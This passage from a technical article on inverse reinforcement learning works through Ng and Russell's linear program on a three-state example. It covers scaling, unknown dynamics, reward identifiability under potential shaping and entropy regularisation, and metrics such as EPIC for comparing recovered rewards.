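| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.9, 2.9, 1 | 5.8 |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.9, 1.9, 1 | 3.8 |
| above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

At each threshold the neighbouring answers tie, along with everything between them.

As $\lambda$ rises, the rewards become zero one by one, starting with the one that helps least to explain the policy. State 3 has the largest coefficient because an agent that keeps going right stays there for ever. Penalising state 1 also helps, since going left leads there from both state 1 and state 2. Penalising state 2 helps slightly less.

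The program returns the true reward, (0, 0, 1), only when $\lambda$ is between 2 and 3.8. Below that range it adds negative rewards in states 1 and 2 that the agent does not face, because they increase the margins by more than the $\lambda$ term subtracts. Above it, even the reward in state 3 adds less to the margins than the $\lambda$ term subtracts. The program recovers the true reward in the middle range because that reward's only non-zero entry is at the most useful state and equals the bound. The true reward enters the calculation only through the policy. If it had been (−3, −1, 0), which also makes "always right" the only optimal policy, every line of the table would be the same and none would be correct. The program does not return the feasible reward (0.5, 0, 1) at any $\lambda$, since away from the thresholds every entry is −1, 0 or 1. If the true reward in state 3 were 5, the program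 would still return 1 there, because that is the bound.

An analyst who knows that no reward is negative can replace the bounds with $0 \leq R_i \leq 1$. The program then returns (0, 0, 1) for every $\lambda$ below 3.8, including zero, so knowing the sign of the rewards does more to determine the answer than tuning the penalty does.

### Choosing λ

The jump from (0, 0, 1) to zero, with no gradual shrinking in between, is a general feature of the program. Doubling a reward doubles its margins and its penalty, and therefore its score. If some feasible reward has a positive score, the solver scales it up until an entry reaches the bound. If none does, the best score is zero, which the zero reward attains. Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell describe the threshold between these two cases as a phase transition, and concludes that the best $\lambda$ lies just below it, where the reward is simplest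 without being zero.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) gives a formula for a value of $\lambda$ at which zero is guaranteed to be optimal. With one rival action, this value is the largest absolute coefficient of the summed margin, which is 3.8 in the example. With several, the summed margin has a kink at zero and so has many candidate gradients there, and the formula uses the one whose largest entry is smallest. The optimality constraints can lower the actual threshold but not raise it, because they only remove rewards that compete with zero. In practice, Zhu and colleagues find the threshold by bisection, repeatedly solving the program and halving the interval according to whether the answer is zero.

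A $\lambda$ that works for one problem may not work for another. Suppose the agent in the example could also stay where it is. In state 3, staying has the same effect as going right, so the margin there is zero under every reward. In state 2, staying replaces going left as the second-best action. The summed margin becomes $-R_1 - 0.9R_2 + 1.9R_3$, and all three thresholds halve, to 0.9, 1 and 1.9. With $\lambda = 3$, the program used to return the true reward, but now it returns a reward of zero in every state.

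Setting $\lambda$ just below the threshold also amounts to guessing that the true reward is sparse. Dong makes a similar point about sparse signals, where solving the program exactly doesn't prove that the solution is the original signal. The guess suits Ng and Russell's first experiment well, because only one square of a 5 × 5 grid carries the true reward. An agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, where the task ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The program for this grid has 75 variables and 250 constraints. *Learning from humans*, a magazine article on the method in The Gradient, reproduces Ng and Russell's plots, which show the single rewarded square and an estimate that gets simpler as $\lambda$ rises. Shaz-5, a programmer who re-ran the experiments, describes the recovered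 reward in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* as a close approximation of the true one but gives no measure of the error.

### When there are too many states

The program's size grows in proportion to the number of states and the number of actions, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) cite a worst-case time of order $N^{3.5}$ for a typical solver, where $N$ is the number of variables or constraints, and add that solvers tend to be far faster in practice. Their timings of a related linear program, which looks for a good policy instead of a reward, support this. On an ordinary desktop computer, a 16 × 16 grid took 1.46 seconds and a 256 × 256 grid took 589 seconds. The larger grid has 256 times as many states and took about 400 times as long. At the worst-case rate, it would have taken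 hundreds of millions of times as long.

Ng and Russell's program is harder to solve than those figures suggest. Each constraint in Syed and colleagues' version involves only the few squares that can lead to a given square, but $F_{ia}$ contains the inverse matrix $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$. On a grid with random moves, every state can eventually reach nearly every other, so almost all of the inverse's entries are non-zero. For a 256 × 256 grid, it has about 4.3 billion entries, which take up 34 gigabytes in double precision. One way to avoid this is to keep the values as unknowns and add the Bellman equations as constraints, as Dong does. The program then has $n$ more variables, but each constraint involves only a few of them.

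Smaller problems are quick to solve. Zhu and colleagues' program took 1.65 seconds on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions. They wrote it in CVXPY, a Python library that lets users enter the objective and constraints almost as they appear on paper and converts them for a solver. The main argument for their version is reproducibility. Most other IRL methods search for a local optimum, and which one they find may depend on where they start. This is a serious flaw in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers may plan later experiments around the reward they infer for an animal. In a convex problem, every local optimum is also a global one, though several solutions may tie.

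On that grid, the cosine similarity between the true and recovered rewards was 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In the three-state example, (−1, 0, 1) scores 0.71 against the true reward, and (−1, −1, 1) scores 0.58. Zhu and colleagues computed the optimal policy for the recovered reward, and it matched the true policy in 94% of states. The constraints guarantee that the observed policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6%, about fifteen squares, must be ties or near-ties within the solver's numerical tolerance. Summing the margins allows such ties, because a wide margin in one state can make up for a zero margin in another.

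Even with fast software, listing the states soon becomes impossible. A car described by its position and velocity, with 120 levels of each, has 14,400 states, and a third quantity at the same resolution would bring the number to 1.7 million. Ng and Russell's first extension therefore replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of known features of the state:

$$R(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \alpha_j\,\phi_j(s)$$

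The unknowns are now the $d$ weights $\alpha_j$. A policy's value under $R$ is the sum of its values with each feature alone as the reward, weighted by the $\alpha_j$, so it is still linear in the unknowns. The optimality condition is therefore still a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and alternative action. There may be infinitely many of them, so the program imposes them only at a large sample of states.

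The true reward might not be a weighted sum of the chosen features, in which case no useful choice of weights may satisfy every inequality. Ng and Russell turn the constraints into penalties. If the observed action beats a rival by $x$, the pair contributes

$$p(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \geq 0 \\ 2x & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

A shortfall counts double. Since $p(x)$ is the smaller of $x$ and $2x$, an auxiliary variable that lies below both keeps the program linear.

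The reward (1, 0, 1) shows the effect of softening the constraints. Suppose that the analyst's only feature marks the two ends of the row, so the reward must be $\alpha$, 0, $\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. The margins are $-0.1\alpha$, $0.9\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Under the strict constraints, the margin in state 1 requires $\alpha \leq 0$ and the margin in state 3 requires $\alpha \geq 0$, so $\alpha$ must be 0. The softened program gives $\alpha = 1$ a score of $-0.2 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.7$ and chooses it. The resulting reward correctly makes the far end attractive, although the observed action in state 1 is not optimal under it. The penalty factor of 2 is another heuristic, but in this example the program would choose zero only if the factor exceeded 19.

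Ng and Russell tried this version on mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car arrives, with no discounting. According to project slides titled *irl slides*, Ng and Russell built a model by dividing position and velocity into a 120 × 120 grid, and imposed the conditions at about 5,000 states. The features were 26 equally spaced bell-shaped curves over the car's position, so the reward did not depend on velocity. In Shaz-5's re-run, the program produced a reward with the structure of the true one. The features made this easier because the true reward changes only at the goal and therefore depends only on position.

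### When the dynamics are unknown

The program needs transition probabilities even for actions the agent never takes. Ng and Russell's second extension does without them, provided the analyst can simulate the environment and can find an optimal policy for any given reward. As Vaidyanath and The Gradient describe it, the algorithm compares the returns of whole policies from a fixed starting state:

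1. Estimate the observed policy's return from sampled trajectories, feature by feature, and do the same for a randomly chosen rival policy.
2. Solve a linear program for bounded weights that maximise the observed policy's lead over every rival so far, with shortfalls counting double.
3. Find an optimal policy for the resulting reward, add it to the rivals, and return to step 2.

The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the analyst is satisfied with the result.

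In the three-state example, with one feature per state, suppose the agent starts in state 1. The observed policy always goes right, so its discounted visits to the three states are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. If the first rival always goes left, its visits are 10, 0 and 0, and the observed policy leads by $-9R_1 + 0.9R_2 + 8.1R_3$. The reward (−1, 1, 1) gives the largest lead within the bounds. Under that reward, states 2 and 3 give the same reward, so an agent that shuttles between them does as well as one that always goes right. Suppose the planner returns the shuttling policy, whose visits are about 1, 4.74 and 4.26. The observed policy's lead over it is $3.84(R_3 - R_2)$. With both rivals in the program, the best reward is (−1, −1, 1). The only optimal behaviour from state 1 is then to go right at every step, so the loop stops. But the planner could equally have returned "always right" after the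 first round, and the analyst would have stopped at (−1, 1, 1), with no sign that another policy did equally well under that reward.

Ng and Russell tested this algorithm on a continuous version of the grid. The state is a point in a unit square, and each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus noise. The true reward is 1 in a corner square of side 0.2 and 0 elsewhere, and the features are two-dimensional bell-shaped curves. Shaz-5 calls the solutions "reasonable". Each round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem from scratch, which takes a lot of computation in larger problems. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as not very practical but an important first step.

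The alternative is to estimate the transition probabilities from data and put the estimates into the original program. This is risky, because the program requires only that each gain be at least zero. A reward that just meets a constraint under the estimated probabilities may just miss it under the true ones. Komanduru and Honorio designed a version that leaves room for error:

$$\min_R \; \sum_i |R_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{F}_{ia}R \geq 1 \quad \text{for every state } i \text{ and action } a \neq \pi(i)$$

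The hat marks estimated quantities. This problem has the form of a support-vector machine, a method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, and the same auxiliary variables turn it into a linear program. It has no $\lambda$ and can't return a zero reward. If no reward makes the observed policy strictly optimal under the estimates, the problem has no solution. Ng and Russell's program would still return a reward, possibly zero, under which at least one other action ties with the observed one.

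In the example, with the true probabilities, the answer is (−0.1, 0, 1). The true reward gives state 1 a margin of only 0.9, and adding a small penalty there raises the margin to 1 with a slightly smaller change to the reward than increasing it in state 3. So this version also misses the true reward slightly. It is designed to guarantee that the observed policy is optimal under the reward it returns.

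The guarantee rests on a quantity $\beta$, the largest margin that some reward can achieve in every state at once when its absolute values sum to 1. Suppose every entry of every $\hat F_{ia}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Scaling up the reward that achieves $\beta$ gives a solution to the estimated problem whose absolute values sum to $1/(\beta - \varepsilon)$, so the minimiser $\hat R$ is no larger than that. The true gains then satisfy

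$$F_{ia}\hat{R} \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon\sum_i |\hat{R}_i| \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta - \varepsilon}$$

The right-hand side is non-negative as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most $\beta/2$. In the example $\beta$ is about 0.91, so the estimates could be off by 0.45 and the observed policy would still be optimal.

How much data this takes depends on how errors in the probabilities carry over into $\hat F$. If every state is reachable from the start in one step with probability at least $\alpha$, Komanduru and Honorio show that the reward is correct with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after $m$ samples, where

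$$m \geq \frac{64\,C^2}{\alpha\beta^2}\,\log\frac{4nk}{\delta}, \qquad C = \frac{1 + (n-1)\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor $C$ reflects how much the errors can grow. With everything else fixed, the bound grows as $n^2\log(nk)$, but it also depends steeply on the discount factor $\gamma$. For five states, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9 while holding $\beta$ fixed multiplies the bound by about 71,000. The bound is infinite when $\beta$ is zero, because if the best available reward leaves a tie, any error in the estimates can break it the wrong way.

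Komanduru and Honorio compared the two programs on thirty random environments with five states and five actions, and on another thirty with seven of each. The discount factor was 0.1 and $\beta$ was about 0.0032, so the predicted number of samples, $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$, was roughly 8 million in the smaller environments. They estimated the probabilities from trajectories with random actions, solved both programs with the same estimates, and tested the rewards against the true probabilities. The support-vector version reached 100% success soon after the predicted number of samples, while the original program's success rate was much lower. The original program's score must depend on $\lambda$, which the paper does not give. A large enough $\lambda$ would make the program return the zero reward, which always passes because the test only required every gain to be at least zero.

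The random actions matter too, since records of an optimal agent alone would have left most of the probabilities unknown.

### When the behaviour is inconsistent

The strict program requires a single reward that makes every observed choice optimal. If the agent switches goals or makes mistakes, constant rewards may be the only ones that meet this requirement. The program then returns a reward of zero for any positive $\lambda$.

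Zhu and colleagues handle changing goals by dividing a trajectory into segments and solving a separate program for each, over only the states visited in it. The transition probabilities between those states may no longer sum to 1, so they rescale them, and they treat an action that could only lead outside those states as staying put. In their test, an agent on a 48 × 48 grid chases a reward that jumps to a new square whenever the agent collects it. Over 2,022 moves and 48 jumps, the square with the largest estimated reward was always the correct one. Each segment took about 9 milliseconds to solve. The test was easy because the experimenters supplied the points at which the goal changed and each chase ended on the rewarded square, so a much cruder method could also have found it.

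Softer constraints are more useful when the demonstrator makes occasional mistakes. Dong gives a version in which the observed action should beat each alternative by 1, but each constraint has a slack variable that allows a shortfall and adds a penalty to the objective. The objective also penalises the squares of the weights, so the problem is a quadratic program rather than a linear one, but standard solvers can handle it too. Kim and colleagues start from the occupancy measure instead. They replace the requirement of a zero duality gap with an upper limit on the gap, and the constraints remain linear. The user must supply this limit, based on how far from optimal the demonstrator is known to be. Maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods include the mistakes in a probability model of the demonstrator.

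Syed and colleagues' linear program finds a new policy without choosing a reward. It solves for the policy's occupancy frequencies, maximising its smallest margin over the expert across a set of possible rewards. Up to estimation error, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert whatever mixture of those rewards is the true one. They tested it in a driving simulator with an expert that drove fast but hit other cars and ran off the road. Averaged over 10,000 random mixtures of the three aims (speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road), the expert scored 8.25, the linear program's policy 8.84 and a slower iterative method 9.83. The program may be good enough for an apprentice, but it doesn't tell an analyst what the expert was pursuing.

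## How much of the true reward can a policy reveal?

In the three-state example, Ng and Russell's linear program returned the true reward only for a middle range of λ, and an analyst cannot find that range from the observed behaviour. A better program would not help, because if two rewards produce the same policy, the policy alone cannot show which is the true one. An analyst can learn only the features shared by every reward that produces the observed policy, and these features are called *identifiable*.

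Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group rewards together if they would produce exactly the same data, however much the analyst collected. The analyst can at best identify the group that contains the true reward. Any reward in that group may be enough to find a good policy for the same environment, but the differences within the group matter to someone who wants to read a secret reward or predict behaviour in a different environment.

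### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An optimal policy therefore cannot reveal the scale of the rewards, such as whether the owner counts them in pounds or pence.

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal in a task that never ends, but it can if the agent's actions affect how long the task lasts. Suppose the three-state task ends once the agent has collected the reward in state 3. Under the true reward, an agent in state 1 earns 0.81 by going right and nothing by staying put. Adding 1 to every reward gives (1, 1, 2). Going right then earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 \times 2 = 3.52$ before the task ends, but staying in state 1 forever earns 10, so the best policy is now to avoid state 3.

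In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a much larger family of harmless changes, known as potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state in which the agent lands. The proof is short. Along any endless trajectory, the discounted sum of the added terms is

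$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from $s_0$ by $\Phi(s_0)$, and the differences between policies do not change.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that adding a constant $c$ to the reward is a special case of potential shaping, with $\Phi = c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. This also explains why a constant shift can change which policy is optimal in tasks that end. If an episode stops at time $T$, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards includes a leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on when and where the agent stopped. Skalse and colleagues' definition removes that term by requiring the potential to be zero in terminal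 states, which rules out a non-zero constant potential.

Shaping can make a reward look completely different. In the endless version of the example, take the optimal values (8.1, 9, 10) as the potential. The rewards become:

| State | Reward for going left | Reward for going right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.71 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0 |

The shaped reward no longer singles out state 3. It penalises each wrong move immediately, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would act correctly. This is why engineers use shaping to speed up learning when the real reward comes late. It also means that an analyst cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it is collecting a reward now or expects one later.

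Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As Gleave and colleagues state it, for any added term that is not potential shaping, there is some reward and some environment for which the old and new rewards share no optimal policy. So scaling and shaping are the only changes that preserve optimal policies in every environment. An analyst who watches one agent in one environment has to allow for many other changes that would also leave the agent's policy optimal.

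### What a deterministic policy fixes

An earlier formula gave every feasible reward on states and actions as $v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)v(s') - \delta(s,a)$. The part with $v$ is potential shaping. The shortfall $\delta$ is zero for the prescribed action and can be any non-negative number for the others. Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability similarly determines which actions have zero shortfall, but not the size of the other shortfalls. In state 2 of the example, going left has a shortfall of 1.71, but the same policy would be optimal if the shortfall were 0.001 or a million.

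Knowing that the reward depends only on the state narrows the possibilities considerably. The feasible set in the example is then the same wedge as before, and every reward in it is highest in state 3, possibly tied with another state. This is enough for a poacher who only wants to find the best valley. The order of the other two states is still unknown, since (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) are both in the set.

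This requires the whole policy. If the true reward were (0.95, 0, 1), an agent in state 1 would earn 9.5 by staying and 9.05 by walking to state 3. A poacher who watched only that agent would wrongly conclude that state 1 was the best place.

### What a random policy adds

An entropy-regularised policy gives away more, because it shows how much better one action is than another. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, which at each step is a temperature $\tau$ times the entropy $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)$. With the bonus included in the values, the optimal policy is

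$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}\right), \qquad V(s) = \tau\log\sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, and better actions get higher probabilities. For any two actions $a$ and $b$, $\tau\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$ equals $Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$, so an analyst who knows the temperature $\tau$ can compute the difference in their Q-values from the action probabilities.

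Cao and colleagues turned this into an exact description of the remaining ambiguity. For a policy that gives every action a positive probability, choose any function $v$ of the state. There is then exactly one reward for which the policy is optimal and $v$ is the value function:

$$r(s,a) = \tau\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy and substituting $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$ shows that every candidate has this form. Conversely, if we define $r$ by the formula for some $v$ and set $V = v$, then $Q(s,a) = \tau\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, $V = v$ satisfies the equation for $V$. Cao and colleagues complete the proof by showing that the equation has no other solution.

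The policy now determines the shortfalls, so only the shaping remains unknown. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives $n(k-1)$ independent numbers and leaves $n$ unknown, one for each state. In the example, the policy gives three of the six numbers.

Those three are enough if the reward depends only on the state. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the true reward is still (0, 0, 1). The agent then goes right with probability 0.67 in state 1, 0.85 in state 2 and 0.74 in state 3. The log odds of going right, 0.71, 1.74 and 1.03, equal the differences in value between going right and going left. Since both actions in a state collect the same reward, each difference is 0.9 times the difference in value between the two destinations. The values of states 2 and 3 are therefore 0.79 and 1.94 higher than the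 value of state 1. Setting the value of state 1 to zero and putting these values into the formula gives the reward (−1.11, −1.11, −0.11), which is the true reward with 1.11 subtracted from every entry. Choosing a different value for state 1 changes only the constant subtracted, so the candidate rewards form a line rather than the wedge left by the deterministic policy.

The calculation requires the temperature $\tau$. Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so an analyst who doesn't know $\tau$ cannot recover the reward's scale. The calculation also requires accurate action probabilities. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent goes left in state 1 only about once in 3,300 visits, so an observer would need many visits to estimate that probability by counting, while an attacker who holds the released policy can read it directly.

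The free function $v$ does not affect comparisons between policies in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that $r = \log\pi$, with the temperature set to 1, gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does. An entropy-regularised optimal policy reveals the ranking of all policies, and their differences in value if the temperature is known, whereas a deterministic one reveals only which policy is best.

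### A second environment or discount factor

To pin down $v$, an analyst needs something that changes the weight of the future but not the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two entropy-regularised agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy gives an expression for the same $r(s,a)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)v(s') - v(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\tilde v(s') + \tilde v(s)$$

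where the tildes mark the second agent. These are $nk$ linear equations in the $2n$ unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine $v$ up to a constant, and hence the reward up to a constant shift.

The simplest second agent has a discount factor of 0, so it optimizes only immediate reward. In the example, it goes left and right equally often in every state because both actions give the same immediate reward. This rules out $r = \log\pi$, under which the same agent would go right 67% of the time in state 1, and shows that the reward depends only on the state. The first agent's policy then reveals the rest, as before. A second agent with the original discount factor but swapped controls would also be enough.

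Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that an analyst can run in advance. The test places the matrices $I - \gamma_1 P^1_a$ and $I - \gamma_2 P^2_a$ side by side, with one block of rows for each action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the combined matrix has rank $2n-1$. If the two experts differ only in their discount factors, this simplifies to the condition that constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same under every action. The three-state example satisfies this condition. Under the same condition, a single entropy-regularised agent is enough if the reward is known to depend only on the state, which is why the earlier calculation worked.

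Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of agents cannot identify the reward when part of the environment, such as the weather or the stock market, is beyond the agents' control. A bonus for rainy days, for example, raises the value of every policy equally, so it never affects a choice. Restricting the reward to a few known features can restore identifiability if none of them includes such a bonus. A tiny error in estimated transition probabilities can also change a matrix's rank. Cao and colleagues add that even a solvable system may be so sensitive to error that the answer is useless in practice.

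Observing one agent with a deadline can replace observing a second agent. As the deadline approaches, the future counts for less, so the agent's policy changes from step to step even though its reward does not. Cao and colleagues prove that one set of such policies can determine the reward up to a constant if the analyst knows the final payoff. In deterministic environments where the agent can stay in its starting state, a horizon one step longer than the time needed to reach any state is enough. In the example, three steps are enough for an agent that starts in state 1.

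All these results assume that the reward is the same each time. This is a strong assumption to make about two people, but it is natural for software. If an owner trains patrol policies for two parks with one reward function and releases both, an attacker may be able to learn more about that reward than a single policy would reveal.

Without such extra data, using a recovered reward in a new environment is risky. Suppose the reward depends on the landing state, and an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for landing in the first state and subtracting 1 for the second changes no behaviour. If the action leads only to the first state in the new environment, the error no longer cancels. Skalse and colleagues show that, for rewards of this kind, the old data place no limit on an action's expected reward wherever the transition probabilities have changed.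 Their proof doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on states and actions. For those, Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which policies from several environments determine the best policy in another, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

### Reporting one reward

An analyst who has only one policy and needs one reward must add a convention. The simplest sets $v$ to zero and reports $\tau\log\pi$, a representative that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses. Economists often fix the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this to any rule of the form

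$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s)$$

where the analyst chooses the weights $\mu$ and the target $g$. Exactly one candidate satisfies each rule. An analyst can find it by estimating the policy and then solving a linear Bellman equation.

The recovered reward is correct only if the rule is true. Suppose an analyst of the example assumes that going left always gives zero reward. The only reward function that fits both the policy and this rule gives 0.9 for going right in states 2 and 3, and zero for going right in state 1. It rewards each move that ends in state 3, whereas the true reward function rewards being there. Both produce the same random policy, but the rule is false in state 3, where the true reward for going left is 1.

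Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the candidate with the smallest average squared reward, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. They present it as a canonical representative and acknowledge that choosing it does not remove the ambiguity. The choice gives a definite target, so they can analyze how fast an estimate approaches it. For states described by $d$ continuous numbers and Q-functions with smoothness $q$, the squared error after $N$ observed steps shrinks roughly as $N^{-2q/(2q+d)}$. With $q = 2$ and $d = 4$, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data. They also prove that no method can improve on the exponent in the worst case. These results assume known transition probabilities, and a further theorem covers the case where the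 analyst must approximate them.

Learning is faster when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the weights falls as $1/n$ in the number of demonstrations $n$. In deterministic environments, no method can do better except by logarithmic factors, provided the expert's reward belongs to the assumed class. The theorem requires every change in the weights to alter the agent's behaviour. Using one feature per state would violate this in the example, because raising all three weights by the same amount has no effect. Fixing one state's weight at zero solves this.

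The two rates describe convergence to different targets. With more data, Belomestny and colleagues' estimate gets closer to the canonical reward, which may be far from the true one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's estimate approaches the true weights if their assumptions hold, because those assumptions remove the ambiguity.

### Judging a recovered reward

The easiest test of a recovered reward is whether it has the same optimal policies as the true one. IRL is designed to pass this test, so passing is weak evidence. A stricter test is whether the two rewards put all policies in the same order. The reward (0.5, 0, 1) passes the first test but fails the second. Under the true reward, an agent that stands still in state 1 and one that moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 both earn nothing, but under (0.5, 0, 1) standing still earns more. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification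 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a reason to prefer the stricter test. If a distance between rewards is small exactly when the worst-case loss from acting on the wrong one is small, then it must be zero exactly when the two rewards order policies identically.

Researchers have more often tested a recovered reward by training a new policy on it and measuring how well that policy performs. Gleave and colleagues object that a bad result may mean only that the training failed. A good result can also hide an error in the reward. If a user prefers state A to B and B to C, and the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The error appears only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

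Comparing two rewards directly avoids training, but the obvious method, which divides each reward by its size and measures the difference, is unreliable. The L1 version uses the sum of absolute values, L2 the square root of the sum of squares, and L∞ the largest absolute value. The table compares five candidates with the true reward, (0, 0, 1).

| Candidate | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Pearson correlation | "Always right" optimal? | Same order of policies? |
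|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 1) | 1.33 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.33 | 0.92 | 1 | undefined | Yes, like every policy | No |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.87 | Yes | No |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 | No | No |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.87 | Yes | No |

The first candidate, which the linear program returned for small λ, is the true reward doubled and shifted down by 1. It ranks all policies correctly, yet its L1 and L2 distances from the true reward are the largest in the table, and two of its three entries are negative where the true ones are zero. The constant reward (1, 1, 1), which does not distinguish between policies, is equally far from the true reward on all three measures. The reward (1, 0, 1) is closer in L1 and L2 distance than either, even though the observed policy is not optimal under it.

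The squared L2 distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their dot product. For unrelated vectors with many entries, the dot product is usually close to zero, so the distance is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The distance of 0.92 is therefore misleading, because it makes a perfect recovery up to scale and shift look about two-thirds as far off as a random guess. The attack experiments of Prakash and colleagues have the same problem because they relied on plain distances.

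Pearson correlation subtracts each reward's average before comparing, so shifts and positive scaling don't affect it. That is enough to compare rewards on states in this example, but shaping can still change the correlation. Across the six state-action pairs, the table of fines for wrong moves has a correlation of only 0.13 with the true reward, although the two rewards rank all policies identically.

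Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to ignore shaping too. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. If a potential lowers the reward for leaving $s$, it lowers the average reward from $s$ by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the two. A similar cancellation happens at $s'$. The distance, which runs from 0 to 1, is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. With uniform draws, EPIC puts (−1, −1, 1) at distance 0 from the true reward, (−1, 0, 1) at 0.26 and (1, 0, 1) at 0.5, which is a sensible order. *STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC is equivalent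 to half an L2 distance between the rewards after conversion and normalisation, so the plain L2 distance fails because it leaves out the conversion.

EPIC requires rewards to agree in every possible environment, which can be too strict. If an analyst stores the fines as six numbers, one for each state and action, EPIC applies them even to transitions that cannot occur, such as going left from state 3 and arriving in state 1. With uniform draws, the distance from the true reward is then 0.66, larger than for (1, 0, 1). *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes a related criticism, that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The STARC distances can use the environment's transition probabilities, which suits a reward reconstruction attack because the environment is known and fixed.

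Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the recovered one, but the bound is loose. For the three-state example with uniform draws, it is more than 1,000 times the EPIC distance. No policy in that example can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.01.

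## What if the observed behaviour is random or imperfect?

The optimality condition requires the agent to act optimally in every state, so a wrong action in just one state can exclude the true reward. Suppose the true reward in the three-state example is still (0, 0, 1), but the agent goes left instead of right in one state. The table shows what an analyst would conclude if they assumed the policy was optimal.

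| State with the wrong action | Rewards that fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $R_3 \geq R_1 \geq 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$ | (0.95, 0, 1) |
| 2 | $R_1 = R_2 = R_3$ | (1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | $R_2 \geq R_3 \geq R_1$ | (0, 1, 0.5) |

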